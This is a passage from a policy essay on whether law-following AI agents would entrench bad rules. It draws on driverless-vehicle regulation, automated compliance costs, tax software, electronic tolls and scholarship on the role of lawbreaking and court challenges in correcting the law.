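Some legislatures added duties while federal regulators were removing obstacles. A Texas law passed in 2025 and in force since late May 2026 requires operators of driverless vehicles to have authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend or revoke it. Their vehicles must also carry a camera. Texans can file complaints about the vehicles on the department's website, ABC13 Houston reports. The legislature passed the law the year before the flood and the construction-zone recalls, so it was not reacting to them.

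New California regulations allowed companies to test heavy self-driving trucks on public roads, and by August 2026 Aurora and its competitor Kodiak had permits to test with safety drivers aboard, according to the OECD's *California Permits Public Road Testing of Self-Driving Trucks Amid Safety Concerns* (2026). That month the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles over the regulations, Jenkins (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

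On 25 August 2026, China's national lawmakers began reviewing a broader change, a draft of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a special chapter on self-driving cars. The draft would require a car's manufacturer or importer to deal with the case if the car commits a traffic violation while driving itself. Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026) says the draft would also require liability insurance for all autonomous vehicles and ban advertising that exaggerates what they can do.

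Holding manufacturers responsible for violations could change their view of traffic law. Suppose a company has 10,000 cars on the road, each car commits one petty violation a week, and the authorities fine the company $100 each time. The company would owe $52 million a year. Human drivers committing the same violations would mostly pay nothing, because police would rarely notice. The company might respond by making its cars follow the law more strictly. If that slowed them down too much, it could lobby for a better rule, using detailed records from its cars as evidence. So far this is only a possibility. The Chinese proposal was at its first reading, and none of the reported provisions changes how fast a car may go or where it must stop.

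### Who asked for what

When traffic rules have conflicted with driverless vehicles, companies and officials have programmed the vehicles to follow the rules less strictly, exempted them from the rules, or changed the rules. Each option had different supporters.

Waymo made its cars follow traffic law less strictly because its passengers wanted to arrive sooner, other motorists did not want to be stuck behind a Waymo, and the company wanted to expand. It needed nobody's permission to make the change. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian who had a Waymo accelerate just after he passed in front of it, told Bindley that he preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly, but people like him had no say in the software.

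Vehicle developers and their trade associations asked for exemptions because the law otherwise kept their products off the road or made them much more expensive to run. Trade unions and independent truckers were the main opponents. Of the 51 comments FMCSA received on the original beacon request, 25 were generally in favour, 25 expressed concerns and one was neutral.

Support for amending the triangle rule for everyone was scattered. Two individuals told FMCSA that any relief should cover all trucks. The Transport Workers Union wanted larger studies that might lead to a new standard, but gave this as a reason to refuse the exemption. The Fraternal Order of Police, a national police organisation, saw the exemption as a way to collect data for a later change covering every truck. Aurora's suggestion about human drivers was the most promising because Aurora had the money to pursue it. But once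 Aurora had its own exemption, it had no business reason to keep seeking relief for truckers who compete with it for freight.

### Where the comparison with software agents fails

Waymo never promised the kind of obedience that O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind. Ludwick said that its cars are designed to "respect the rules of the road" and to make common-sense decisions involving trade-offs. The company could therefore let its cars follow the rules less strictly whenever strict obedience caused problems. A developer whose agents had to pass a legal test of obedience could not issue an update telling them to skip tap permits, so it would have more reason to seek an exemption or a change in the rule. Waymo's history shows what developers do when they are free to choose, so it is a poor guide to what they would do under a mandate.

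A Waymo waiting behind a delivery truck also delays strangers in the cars behind it, who can see why they are stuck. When an agent waits three weeks for a tap permit, only one household is delayed, and its neighbours will never know. The developer therefore faces less pressure to let its agent bend the rules, but there is also less publicity that might reach the council.

Aurora could tell FMCSA that a driverless truck had no way of setting out warning triangles. Developers of software agents will seldom be able to argue that compliance is physically impossible, because an agent can fill in almost any form, including the one for the tap. They could make that argument only where a rule requires a human body, for instance if householders had to sign the application in ink at the town hall. The council might then accept electronic signatures from approved agents and still require everyone else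 to sign in person.

Aurora also needed only one decision. FMCSA could exempt the company's trucks from the triangle rule nationwide, after a public process with a published test for granting relief. Building permits are issued by thousands of towns and counties, many of which have no procedure for considering complaints that their rules are awkward for an AI agent. The agent's developer would have to persuade these councils one at a time, so it would probably find it easier to make the agent less strict about the rules, unless the law prohibited that.

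## Would cheap compliance keep bad rules alive?

If agents made a rule so easy to obey that users stopped minding it, developers would have less reason to make their agents more lenient or to lobby against the rule. This is the strongest argument that agents would entrench bad rules, because people might complain less about a rule even as many more obeyed it.

Strict compliance by an AI agent can make a rule's burden more or less visible, depending on how much of that burden the agent can remove and how much of the rest its user notices.

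### Compliance zero

The law professor Paul Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that AI will make complying with most regulations so cheap that policymakers can treat the cost as zero. He reasons that compliance consists mostly of simpler legal tasks, such as interpreting rules, keeping up with changes and writing reports, and that AI should do these even better than the harder legal tasks it already helps with. After reviewing the European Union's AI Act, which critics call crippling, he concludes that AI could at least partly automate every supposedly burdensome duty in it. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and he did not time anyone doing the work.

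Ohm's prediction covers only the cost of the reading, judgment and coordination that a rule requires, not the cost of changing behaviour or design to comply. If a city bans facial recognition, for example, its police may have to dismantle an expensive system and find other ways to investigate crimes. His definition excludes those expenses, and it would also exclude the inconvenience of living with a dripping tap for three weeks.

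Ohm welcomes the change because it would remove one of the main objections to new regulation. People could argue instead about whether a rule addresses an important problem and fits it well, and he expects many proposals to fail on those grounds. He also says that a law can be cheap to comply with and still be bad. But many people start asking whether a rule makes sense only after they have spent an evening on its forms, so fewer people may ask if agents fill out the forms for them.

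Courts may even demand more of people when software makes compliance easier. Ohm describes a German case about LAION, a non-profit that compiled the web addresses of billions of images, which developers then used to train AI models. Copyright owners could opt out of such collection in a "machine readable" way, which many experts took to mean a special file for web crawlers. The Hamburg trial court thought that ordinary terms of service might be enough, because AI models can now read them. This remark did not decide the case, which LAION won because the court accepted that it was doing scientific research. Still, on the court's reasoning, a collector would have to read every site's terms because software had made that easy.

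Ohm worries that if AI can comply with a law of any complexity, legislatures may go much further and write laws that no person can understand, and that fraud may flourish in them. He urges lawmakers to keep rules simple enough for people to understand, but that depends on their restraint.

### What stays expensive

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), O'Keefe and Frazier agree with much of Ohm's essay but expect larger costs to remain. The two place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how much to regulate AI, so their agreement on this point is some evidence for it. Their "administrative" and "substantive" costs are roughly paperwork and conduct costs.

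Some tasks will stay expensive because they are physical, like guarding a data centre, or because the rule requires people to do them, like trying to trick a model into misbehaving. Others take a fixed amount of time. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model, no agent can shorten the wait. Some rules require both paperwork and physical work. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality requirements add 23% to the cost of concrete for a nuclear plant and 41% to the cost of steel. An agent could keep the records, but somebody would still have to test the concrete.

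Agents might reduce some waits, though. Householders wait three weeks for a tap permit because the town's permit office is slow, not because the building code requires it. O'Keefe and Frazier imagine government AI systems that answer questions from companies' AI systems almost instantly, and a permit office with such a system might approve a tap in minutes. Even without one, a householder's agent could apply every January for permission to replace every tap in the house, in case one began to drip. Householders would then stop noticing the wait, and the town would collect more in fees.

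O'Keefe and Frazier also propose timing new AI regulation with an *automatability trigger*. Lawmakers would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only once AI could do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who, without authorisation, exports the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of an AI model that would greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. Human experts currently do much of the testing for that ability, which a small firm might not be able to afford. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to be available to every affected firm on fair terms, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and have false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each. O'Keefe and Frazier offer these numbers only as illustrations.

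O'Keefe and Frazier concede that a trigger could delay a rule for too long if dangerous models arrived before the cheap test did. A trigger also keeps the paperwork cheap from the first day, so it never becomes expensive enough for people to object, which is a drawback for anyone who hopes that costs will expose bad rules. Meeting the $10,000 limit also doesn't show that the law does any good.

A council could also apply the idea in reverse to an old rule, by suspending the tap permit until its own office could answer applications within a minute. Officials who wanted to keep the permit would then have to automate the process, and the town would find out in the meantime whether anyone missed the permit.

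### Two rules that cost $100

A rough measure of the pressure for repeal is the number of people who obey a rule times the cost each still notices. The table shows this measure for two invented rules, each covering a million people once a year. Before agents, 10% of people obey each rule, at a cost of $100 a time. With agents, everyone obeys. Agents cut the cost to $2 for one rule, which is mostly paperwork, but only to $90 for the other, which mostly restricts what people do.

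| Invented rule | Pressure before agents | Pressure after agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly paperwork | 100,000 people × $100 = $10 million | 1,000,000 people × $2 = $2 million |
| Mostly conduct | 100,000 people × $100 = $10 million | 1,000,000 people × $90 = $90 million |

Ten times as many people now bear the burden of each rule, so pressure to repeal a rule drops only if the burden each person notices falls to less than a tenth of what it was. Pressure falls by 80% for the paperwork rule, which agents therefore entrench, and grows ninefold for the conduct rule, which they expose.

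The result therefore depends on how many people obeyed the rule before. If 90% of people had already obeyed the conduct rule, pressure would be $90 million both before and after agents. Agents are most likely to expose widely ignored rules that restrict what people do, and to entrench rules that people already obey and that consist mainly of forms.

The measure treats a million people who each lose $2 as equal to 20,000 people who each lose $100. That probably overstates the pressure on the paperwork rule, because hardly anyone writes to a legislator about losing $2.

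Users may also fail to notice a cost that agents haven't removed. Suppose the conduct rule still costs each person $90, but agents handle compliance so smoothly that people notice only $5 of it. Pressure for repeal would then be $5 million, half of what it was before agents, even though the true cost would have risen from $10 million to $90 million. The hopeful argument would fail even for the kind of rule that suits it best.

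However, a rule with low costs can still be repealed. O'Keefe and Frazier mention the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 federal rule to cut carbon emissions from power stations, whose expected costs fell well below early estimates, largely because renewable energy got cheaper. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect, and the Environmental Protection Agency repealed it in 2019 under a new president. Opponents also objected to how much power the plan gave the agency, which lower costs did not change.

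### What happened when software did people's taxes

American income tax is a long-running test of what happens when machines take over the paperwork. Lawrence Zelenak (2010) argues in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* that Congress used to avoid imposing difficult calculations on large numbers of people because they did their tax returns by hand. Preparers used computers for 13% of individual returns in 1987, 67% for the 1997 tax year, and 89% for the 2006 tax year. Software helps people only modestly with keeping records, but it can do any amount of arithmetic once they have typed in their figures.

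Over the same period Congress used *phase-outs*, which shrink a tax benefit as a person's income rises, much more often. There were few until the 1980s. In 1997 alone Congress created several new tax benefits for children, education and retirement saving, each with its own phase-out. By 2006, phase-outs affected more than 70 million of the 138 million individual returns.

The *alternative minimum tax*, or AMT, also grew. It makes people calculate their tax a second time with fewer deductions and pay the difference if the second figure is higher. Congress created the first version in 1969 to stop rich people from avoiding tax, and 20,000 taxpayers owed it in 1970. The number reached 1.3 million in 2001 and 4.1 million in 2007, mainly because Congress cut the ordinary income tax without matching cuts to the AMT. By then the AMT had moved far from its original purpose, and 47% of people with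 incomes between $200,000 and $500,000 owed it, compared with only 37% of those with more than $1 million. Software made the second calculation easy.

A commentator at the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, whose 2011 return ran to 59 pages, also blamed software for making it easier for Congress to write incomprehensible law. The economist Donald Marron agreed in *Should We Blame TurboTax for Tax Code Complexity?* (2012). He compared taxpayers who accept more complexity when software handles it to people who eat more cookies when the cookies are low in fat. He was discussing a tongue-in-cheek proposal to ban tax software and paid preparers for a year, which would have immediately put the burden of complexity back on taxpayers.

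Zelenak admits he probably cannot prove that software caused any of this. Software spread across the whole country at about the same time, so there were no similar taxpayers without it to compare against. Congress had also passed some phase-outs before software was common, including several in 1986. In 2001 it voted to repeal two prominent ones gradually, with the repeal taking full effect only in 2010. It also made little new use of some other devices that need just as much arithmetic, such as deductions that start only above a certain percentage of income. Zelenak argues that those devices were poorly suited to hiding tax increases and aiming new benefits at people on low and middle incomes, which is what Congress wanted to do. This is plausible, but it means that software only removed an obstacle, and that politics determined which rules Congress passed.

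The later history of the AMT also counts against the entrenchment argument. While the tax was growing, Congress passed a temporary fix every year to keep it from reaching more than 30 million people. In January 2013 Congress tied the amount of income exempt from the AMT to inflation. The 2017 tax law then raised that amount so far that the number of people paying the AMT fell from about 5 million to about 200,000. Software had made the form easy to complete throughout this period, but people still noticed the money they owed, and Congress narrowed the tax. It did not repeal the AMT, so the remaining payers still calculate their tax twice.

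Taxpayers found other costs harder to see. Zelenak describes the tax system as a "black box" for people subject to these rules. A couple who think their tax rate is 25% expect to keep $750 of an extra $1,000. If they are in the income range where the child tax credit phases out, they keep only $700. TurboTax shows a running total of what the user owes, and someone subject to the AMT may enter a deduction of tens of thousands of dollars and see the total hardly change. A careful user might wonder why, but would miss that clue if an agent did the whole return overnight.

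### Tolls that drivers stopped noticing

*E-ZTax*, by the economist Amy Finkelstein (2009), provides much better evidence of what happens when people stop noticing a charge. American toll roads, bridges and tunnels once collected cash from every driver. Between 1987 and 2005, many adopted systems such as E-ZPass, which deduct the toll from an account as the car passes. They adopted them in different years, and some had not by 2005, so Finkelstein could compare facilities that had these systems with those still collecting only cash. She gathered toll histories for 123 facilities, covering 50 years on average.

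She first checked that drivers were less aware of tolls they paid electronically. In 2007 her team asked 214 people who had taken the Massachusetts Turnpike to an antiques show what toll they had paid that day. Of those who had paid electronically, 62% said they did not know, compared with 2% of those who had paid cash. When pressed to guess, 85% of the electronic payers were wrong, compared with 31% of the cash payers. An earlier survey of regular users of the crossings between New Jersey and New York found a similar gap.

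Finkelstein estimates that electronic collection eventually made tolls 20% to 40% higher than they would otherwise have been. This took about 14 years, by which time roughly 60% of tolls were electronic. Politics seems to explain part of the rise. When drivers paid cash, toll increases were about 75% smaller in state election years than in other years, but this difference disappeared with electronic collection.

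Electronic tolls are also easier to pay, so drivers might have been willing to pay more for a quicker trip. Finkelstein tested this with 40 bridges and tunnels that had switched from collecting tolls at both ends to collecting them at one. The switch halved the trouble of paying but left the toll just as noticeable, and she found little sign that tolls rose afterwards. She also compared roads by how many stops electronic collection saved. In 1985 a driver had to pay eleven times along the Garden State Parkway but only twice on the New Jersey Turnpike. If convenience explained the increases, tolls should have risen most on roads with many stops, but they did not.

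These tests matter for AI agents because an agent can save its user trouble without hiding the cost. One agent might fill in the tap application and ask the householder to approve the $40 fee. Another might pay the fee itself and add it to a monthly bill. Both spare the householder the form, which is the saving Ohm has in mind, but Finkelstein's results suggest that householders would complain less about the permit if the fee were added to a monthly bill.

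Itemising the bill might not help much. Finkelstein found no clear difference between toll authorities that sent drivers monthly statements automatically and those that sent them only on request, though her data could not rule out a fairly large one. Drivers who paid electronically seem to have been inattentive to tolls rather than misled into thinking they were low. In the Massachusetts survey, those who guessed wrong overestimated the toll by an average of $1.33, when the average toll was about $1.15.

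A toll is a price, not a rule that somebody might repeal. Tolls take a small share of most people's income, and Finkelstein warns that the effect could differ for larger taxes. She also could not tell from her data whether the authorities spent the extra money on better roads.

Research on property tax gives her finding some support. Many American homeowners pay the tax in large lump sums, while others pay through escrow, where the mortgage company collects it with the monthly mortgage payment. In *The Hated Property Tax*, Marika Cabral and Caroline Hoxby compared places with more and less escrow. According to a summary by Econlib, they found that people who see the tax less clearly tend to know less about what they pay and tend to face higher tax rates. Politicians often attack a tax that is easy to see. Schwartz (2026), in *'Aloha' to land value taxation and 'Aloha' to tax revolts*, reports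 that more than a dozen states pursued plans to cut or abolish property taxes over the previous year. Schwartz regards some earlier revolts, such as the one that produced California's Proposition 13, as policy disasters, so a visible cost can lead to bad reforms as well as good ones.

Studies of tax withholding, in which employers deduct income tax from wages, give a less clear answer. Dušek's *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?* (2006) used differences in when American states adopted withholding to estimate its effects. It found that withholding raised income tax collections by 24 percent without any change in rates, partly because fewer people avoided paying. Income tax revenue then grew considerably, but much of the growth came from states relying more on income tax and less on other sources. Bagchi and Dušek's later paper, *Tax Withholding and the Size of Government*,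 found that withholding increased tax revenue by about 28 percent.

These revenue figures are weaker evidence for entrenchment than Finkelstein's toll findings. A state that collects more of the tax people already owe will take in more money even if its legislators never raise a rate. Finkelstein also points out that states seem to have introduced withholding when demand for bigger government was growing, so it is hard to say whether withholding led to bigger government or the other way around.

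### When a cheap rule deserves to survive

A rule that survives because agents have made it cheap to obey may now be worth keeping. Suppose the paperwork rule in the table produces $20 of benefit each time somebody obeys it. When compliance cost $100, the rule wasted $80 each time, and a legislature should have repealed it. At $2, it produces a net gain of $18 each time, or $18 million a year across a million people. Its survival would be a success, because the agents would have made an unworkable rule workable.

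Easier calculation has improved at least one tax rule. For years the US tax authority let people work out the interest on some loans with a shortcut called the Rule of 78s, which was inaccurate but easy to do by hand. In 1982 Hewlett-Packard introduced a mass-market financial calculator, and the following year the authority stopped accepting the shortcut for most purposes. Zelenak doubts that the timing was a coincidence. He also looked for new tax policies that had become worthwhile because software could do the arithmetic, but found none that convinced him.

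Better law can also be longer, as the team that coded New Zealand's accident compensation rules found. Cauble (2019) argues that making tax simpler for taxpayers often requires more legislation, and that politicians can use the word "simplification" to disguise other aims. For example, cutting the number of tax brackets hardly simplifies anything, because looking up a rate is easy, but it can reduce the share of tax that richer people pay.

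These replies work best when rules are considered one at a time. If 500 useless rules each cost a person $2 a year, they cost $1,000 in total, but no single rule is worth a campaign to repeal it. The rules may also interact, as phase-outs do when several apply to the same family. Anyone whose agent stopped working would face the original cost of complying with all 500 rules, with little idea of what they required.

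Officials could in theory count such burdens even when citizens no longer feel them, but Congress has tried this with little effect. In 1998 it ordered the tax authority to report every year on what made tax law complicated, and it told its own tax staff to analyse the complexity of major bills. The authority produced its first report in 2000, naming the AMT as a problem, and had not produced another by the time Zelenak wrote. In 2001 the staff warned that a proposed tax cut would expose 18 million more returns to the AMT by 2010, but Congress passed it anyway. Zelenak concluded that legislators would have to restrain themselves. As a test, he suggested that anyone with an ordinary income, basic arithmetic and a calculator should be able to complete a tax return with pencil and paper, even if nobody ever does. A council could hold its permit rules to a similar standard by asking a few householders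 to apply without an agent.

Companies that sell cheap compliance may not want that test to succeed. Marron reports that the journalist Matt Stoller used lobbying data and Intuit's securities filings to argue that the company, which makes TurboTax, has lobbied for years against letting the government prepare simple tax returns for people. That charge is more serious than the complaint that Intuit's software makes complexity tolerable. O'Keefe and Frazier see a related risk that a few approved vendors of compliance software could overcharge, and they suggest that regulators delay any approval scheme until several vendors qualify.

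A developer that wanted the paperwork rule to last would keep its price for each filing low. At $2 a filing, it would take in $2 million a year, and no single user would have much reason to fight the rule. At $60, users would notice, and the pressure for repeal would reach $60 million by the measure in the table.

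## Can the law correct itself if nobody breaks it?

AI agents can protect a bad rule by making it easy to obey. They could also entrench a bad rule that is still burdensome to obey, because widespread lawbreaking can be a sign that a rule is bad, and agents that never broke the rule would remove that sign.

This is compatible with the hopeful argument that lawbreaking hides what a rule costs, because obeying a rule and breaking it produce different information. If everyone applies for the tap permit, the council finds out what the permit costs. It can find out whether the permit prevents leaks only if some people replace their taps without one.

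Suppose the town's householders replace 20,000 taps over ten years, 19,000 of them without a permit. Insurers record leaks from 190 of those and from 10 of the 1,000 taps with permits. The rate is 1% in both groups, which suggests that the permit does little to prevent leaks from taps, although people who apply for permits may differ from people who don't. If agents had obtained permits for all 20,000, the council would know of about 200 leaks but could not tell whether the permits had prevented thousands more or none.

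### Lawbreaking as a warning

*The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) gives the fullest argument that legal systems need some disobedience, and O'Keefe and colleagues rely on it when they accept that claim. Custers starts from the idea that law describes how people should behave, so some gap between rules and conduct is normal. He adds that some rules are unfair from the start and others become unfair as ideas of fairness change.

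People can ask a legislature to change an unfair rule, but the procedure may be closed to the people it harms most. Custers gives the example of apartheid South Africa, where the procedures for changing the law were as unfair as the law itself. In such places people often have to resist before they can negotiate. He infers that noncompliance can occasionally reveal that a rule is not, or is no longer, fair.

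Custers's last premise is that technology leaves less room for noncompliance. Surveillance catches more violations, and *technoregulation* prevents them by design, as when a drone's software stops it from flying near an airport. People can cross out a clause they dislike before signing a paper contract, but not when they accept terms by ticking a box on a website. He concludes that officials will miss signs of unfairness, and that the law will grow rigid and out of date.

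A law-following agent is a kind of technoregulation, so the argument applies to it if the premises hold. The weakest premise is that lawbreaking reveals unfair laws. Custers says only that this happens *occasionally*, and he doesn't estimate how often. Millions of drivers may speed because the limit is too low or because they are in a hurry.

### The comparison with evolution

Custers supports his argument by comparing law to evolution. Mutations and sexual reproduction create genetic variation, and natural selection favours the animals best adapted to their surroundings. In law, disobedience and lenient enforcement create variation, and legislators, judges and police select among the variations. He also warns that most mutations are harmful and that survival is not the same as improvement.

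The analogy holds in one respect, which is that nobody has to know in advance which deviation will turn out well. Householders who skip the tap permit give the council the comparison it needs, even though they are not trying to test the rule.

The analogy between breaking a law and genetic mutation fails because a violation isn't inherited as a mutation can be. If a householder changes a tap without the required permit, the next householder faces the same rule unless somebody notices what happened, draws the right conclusion and drafts an amendment. Unlike genes, legislators can also foresee problems and copy other countries.

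Laws don't lapse just because they go unenforced, either. Custers's example of selection is blasphemy law, which many Western countries stopped enforcing in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed. In Denmark, one of the countries he lists, the last blasphemy conviction was in 1946, but the law remained in force for another seventy years. In February 2017 prosecutors charged a man who had burned a Quran and posted a video of it, the first such case since 1971. Parliament repealed the law that June.

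The Danish law stayed on the books through decades of neglect. Denmark repealed it just after a rare attempt to enforce it, as Grant might have predicted. But prosecutors could not have charged anyone if nobody had broken the law. Denmark legislated on the subject again in December 2023, when it banned the improper treatment of religious texts after a series of Quran burnings.

### What people know about a forbidden thing

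Moxie Marlinspike, a developer of privacy software, makes a bolder claim than Custers. He wrote *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013) just after Colorado and Washington legalised marijuana and Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage. Minnesota's sodomy law had in effect made homosexuality illegal until 2001. He asks how voters could have decided to allow either if police in those states had caught every offender since the 1850s, so that nobody had ever used marijuana or seen a same-sex relationship. He argues that free speech would not have been enough, because people's desires depend on what they have experienced.

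Schneier on Security's *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018) describes how the change might happen. Somebody tries marijuana in private and decides it is harmless, a counterculture forms, and eventually a political movement grows out of it. Arresting the early smokers would have prevented this, though the post describes its account as simplified.

The legal scholar Christina Mulligan wanted limits on automated enforcement, such as red-light cameras and web crawlers that look for pirated music, for a related reason. *Perfect Enforcement Of Law* (Mulligan, 2008) argued that perfect enforcement makes it harder to build momentum against "unjust or unwise laws". In *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, published in Anchoring Truths, the lawyer Steven Foster expects speed cameras to make drivers complain until limits are raised. He still opposes perfect enforcement, mainly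 because he thinks it would weaken virtue and invite tyranny.

Mulligan and Foster could both be right, but about different rules. Drivers know what it is like to go faster, so they know what they lose when a speed limit is strictly enforced. Someone who has never tried a forbidden thing, and knows nobody who has, may not miss it enough to complain.

Marlinspike's version goes too far. Marijuana was legal in Colorado until 1917, and voters could have looked at other countries. Argument can also change laws about conduct that most voters never try. In 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended legalising private homosexual acts between men, largely because it held that private morality was not the law's business. Parliament did so for England and Wales ten years later. But the committee also heard from Peter Wildeblood, a journalist imprisoned for such acts in 1954,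 so even this reform drew on a lawbreaker's experience.

### Keeping enforcement inefficient on purpose

Hartzog and colleagues argue that a society can grow only if people have some ability to break the law, which is one reason they want to keep enforcement inefficient. They describe a police officer in Modesto, California, who checked about 40 red-light camera cases each morning and threw out roughly a fifth of them. They would also let people use some countermeasures, such as masks that defeat facial recognition.

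An officer can forgive a violation only after someone has committed it. A law-following agent never commits one, so its developer would have to build leniency into the agent, for example by letting users overrule it on minor rules.

Custers regards a right to break the law as a contradiction in terms. Rather than give citizens that choice, he would let police and judges depart from a rule if they explain why. In an essay in the *Washington University Law Review*, Thomas (2024) similarly argues that the state has some obligation not to enforce its own law to the maximum.

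Developers could borrow the idea of explained departures. An agent might book the plumber for Saturday and send the council a note explaining why it had skipped the permit. The council would learn far more from 1,900 such notes a year than from 1,900 householders who quietly changed their taps, though the agents would no longer be strictly obeying the law. Few householders would agree to this unless the council promised not to fine them.

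Leniency also harms people, because it leaves room for the biased policing that Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge. Where officers stop drivers because of their race, some people can try something illegal at much less risk than others.

### Citizens who never have to decide

In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, the German legal philosopher Klaus Günther (2026) argues that a legal rule differs from a machine's program because people have to understand it, decide to follow it and remain able to do otherwise. In a democracy they also author the law and are entitled to demand reasons for it. If machines do all the complying, he fears, people will lose the habit of judging what a rule requires, and then the ability to criticise it. This worries him more than the loss of evidence.

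He treats this as a matter of degree, and thinks it would be hard to object to a car that keeps to the speed limit or refuses to start for a drunk driver. He is more troubled by AI-written commands for each individual, and quotes the example of a 51.2 mph limit for a driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. Nobody else would have the same limit, so the political retribution that Jackson counted on could hardly begin. Schneier on Security's *AI and Microdirectives* adds that a defendant would struggle to analyse enough of these commands to challenge one in court. Law-following agents would apply the same permit rule to every house on a street, so neighbours could still discover that they had the same complaint.

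Günther offers no measurements of declining judgment. Finkelstein's study of tolls found that drivers who paid electronically stopped noticing the price. This supports only the narrower worry that people who pay less attention to a rule may criticise it less, even if they can judge it well when asked.

### Cases that begin with an offence

Courts also correct laws, and many challenges begin when a defendant charged with an offence argues that the law is invalid or does not cover what he did. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that when technology makes a violation impossible, Rosa Parks "never gets to the front of the bus" and judges have no offence to review (Stanford CIS, 2010).

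In the United States, people can sometimes challenge a law without breaking it. They can seek a *declaratory judgment*, a court's ruling on what the law is or whether it is valid, without waiting to be punished. A *pre-enforcement challenge* is one brought before the authorities have used the law against the challenger. In *Steffel v. Thompson* (1974), police had threatened to arrest two people for handing out leaflets against the Vietnam War at a Georgia shopping centre. One stayed and was arrested, while the other left and sued. The Supreme Court held that the man who left did not have to risk arrest before asking for a ruling.

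*Browder v. Gayle* (1956), the civil suit that ended bus segregation in Montgomery, Alabama, also took this form. Parks was not a plaintiff, but the plaintiffs included Claudette Colvin and Mary Louise Smith, two teenagers whom police had arrested in 1955 for refusing to give up their seats. The suit did not legally depend on a conviction, but it grew out of disobedience.

Pre-enforcement challenges work worst against rules that are rarely enforced, because the plaintiff normally has to show a credible threat of enforcement. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 but hardly ever prosecuted anyone. When married couples and a doctor, Lee Buxton, challenged the ban in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the Supreme Court dismissed the case, largely because of the lack of prosecutions. That November, Buxton and Estelle Griswold opened a birth-control clinic in New Haven. Police arrested them,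 a court fined them $100 each, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down the ban. If they had kept obeying the law, they would have had no conviction to appeal.

Some courts are less demanding. A Minnesota judge struck down the state's sodomy law in 2001 at the request of people who had not been prosecuted. In Germany, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can ask the constitutional court to review a law even if there is no dispute about its enforcement.

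Strict obedience might help some plaintiffs challenge a rule, because it costs them money. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labelling rule before anyone enforced it, since they had to choose between paying for new labels and risking serious penalties. Aurora likewise sued over warning triangles while obeying the rule. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that people cannot create a right to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that is not imminent. A householder whose agent obeyed a rule that is no longer enforced could face the same objection. She would be in a stronger position if the town had refused her a permit, because she could then challenge that decision.

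When someone challenges a law without having broken it, the judge also has less information. A prosecution involves a real defendant, specific facts, and sometimes a jury that refuses to convict. If the law has not yet been enforced, the judge may have to guess how officials will apply it.

West Virginia courts sometimes treat lawbreaking as a reason to void a law. The state's highest court held in 1992 that a criminal ban can lapse if people have broken it openly and widely for a long time, officials have conspicuously ignored the violations, and the banned conduct is not wrong in itself. Most American courts reject this doctrine. Where it applies, agents that started to obey an unenforced law would weaken the case for voiding it.

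None of these lawsuits would do much about a rule that is foolish but lawful. A judge could solve the householder's problem by declaring that "any alteration" does not include a tap. But if the words plainly do include taps, the council is generally entitled to keep the rule.

### Other ways to get the evidence

Agents could show the burden of a rule without breaking it. *Uncivil Obedience* (2015), a *Columbia Law Review* article, opens with drivers who protested against a 55 mph limit in 1993 by keeping to it, and argues that excessively literal obedience can be a form of dissent. An agent could make a similar point by logging the fees and delays it meets when it complies. But the log would not cover what happens when people ignore the rule, so it could not show that taps installed without permits leak no more than others.

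Other places can supply that half of the evidence. *What If Nothing Works?*, a *Virginia Law Review* article, notes that American marijuana policy ranges from legalisation to heavy enforcement, and has changed over time within New York City. A council can look at leaks in a neighbouring town that requires no permit for taps. But lawmakers may be slow to copy what works. Delaware adopted a version of Idaho's stop-sign rule for cyclists in 2017, 35 years after Idaho did.

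Governments can also license an experiment. Switzerland changed its law in 2021 to allow trial sales of cannabis, and the first sales began in Basel in early 2023. Participants had to be adults who already used the drug, so the trial recruited people who had already broken the law. A trial of conduct nobody had tried before would have to start with beginners, which officials might find harder to approve.

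People would remain free to disobey even if their agents did not. A householder could still install a tap without a permit, and Griswold could have rented rooms and telephoned patients herself. An agent's refusal is therefore much less restrictive than making disobedience impossible, which is what worries Stanford CIS. People would be less free to disobey if the shop's agent refused to sell a tap without seeing a permit, or if an agent kept a record of every forbidden request. Careless lawbreaking would probably fall most. Deliberate disobedience might become easier to notice, since a person who had overruled an agent could hardly claim not to know the rule.

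Much lawbreaking, moreover, exploits people rather than testing a rule. An employer who pays less than the minimum wage has not discovered a flaw in wage law, even if many competitors do the same. Counting violations cannot distinguish this employer from a householder who illegally fits a tap, but looking at who bears the harm often can. Underpaid workers lose money they never agreed to give up, while a badly fitted tap mostly floods the kitchen of the person who chose to fit it, although in a block of flats it can also flood the neighbours.

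### Rules that need disobedience most

Disobedience matters most for rules that ban a practice outright, almost everywhere, because people expect the practice to do harm. Sodomy laws were once such rules. If everybody obeys such a ban, nobody nearby can check whether the practice does harm, and those who would benefit from repeal may not know enough to ask for it. Disobedience also matters when the people a rule hurts cannot vote, as in South Africa under apartheid, or in Alabama in 1955, where officials kept most Black residents off the electoral roll. Legislators there could safely have ignored any number of reports about the harm segregation did.

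The need is much weaker for permits, forms and technical standards. Householders can vote, neighbouring towns have different rules, and the council could run its own trial, such as waiving the tap permit for odd-numbered houses for two years. At 2,000 taps a year, each group would have about 2,000 taps and, at a 1% leak rate, about 20 leaks. That would be enough to detect a large benefit from permits, but not a small one.

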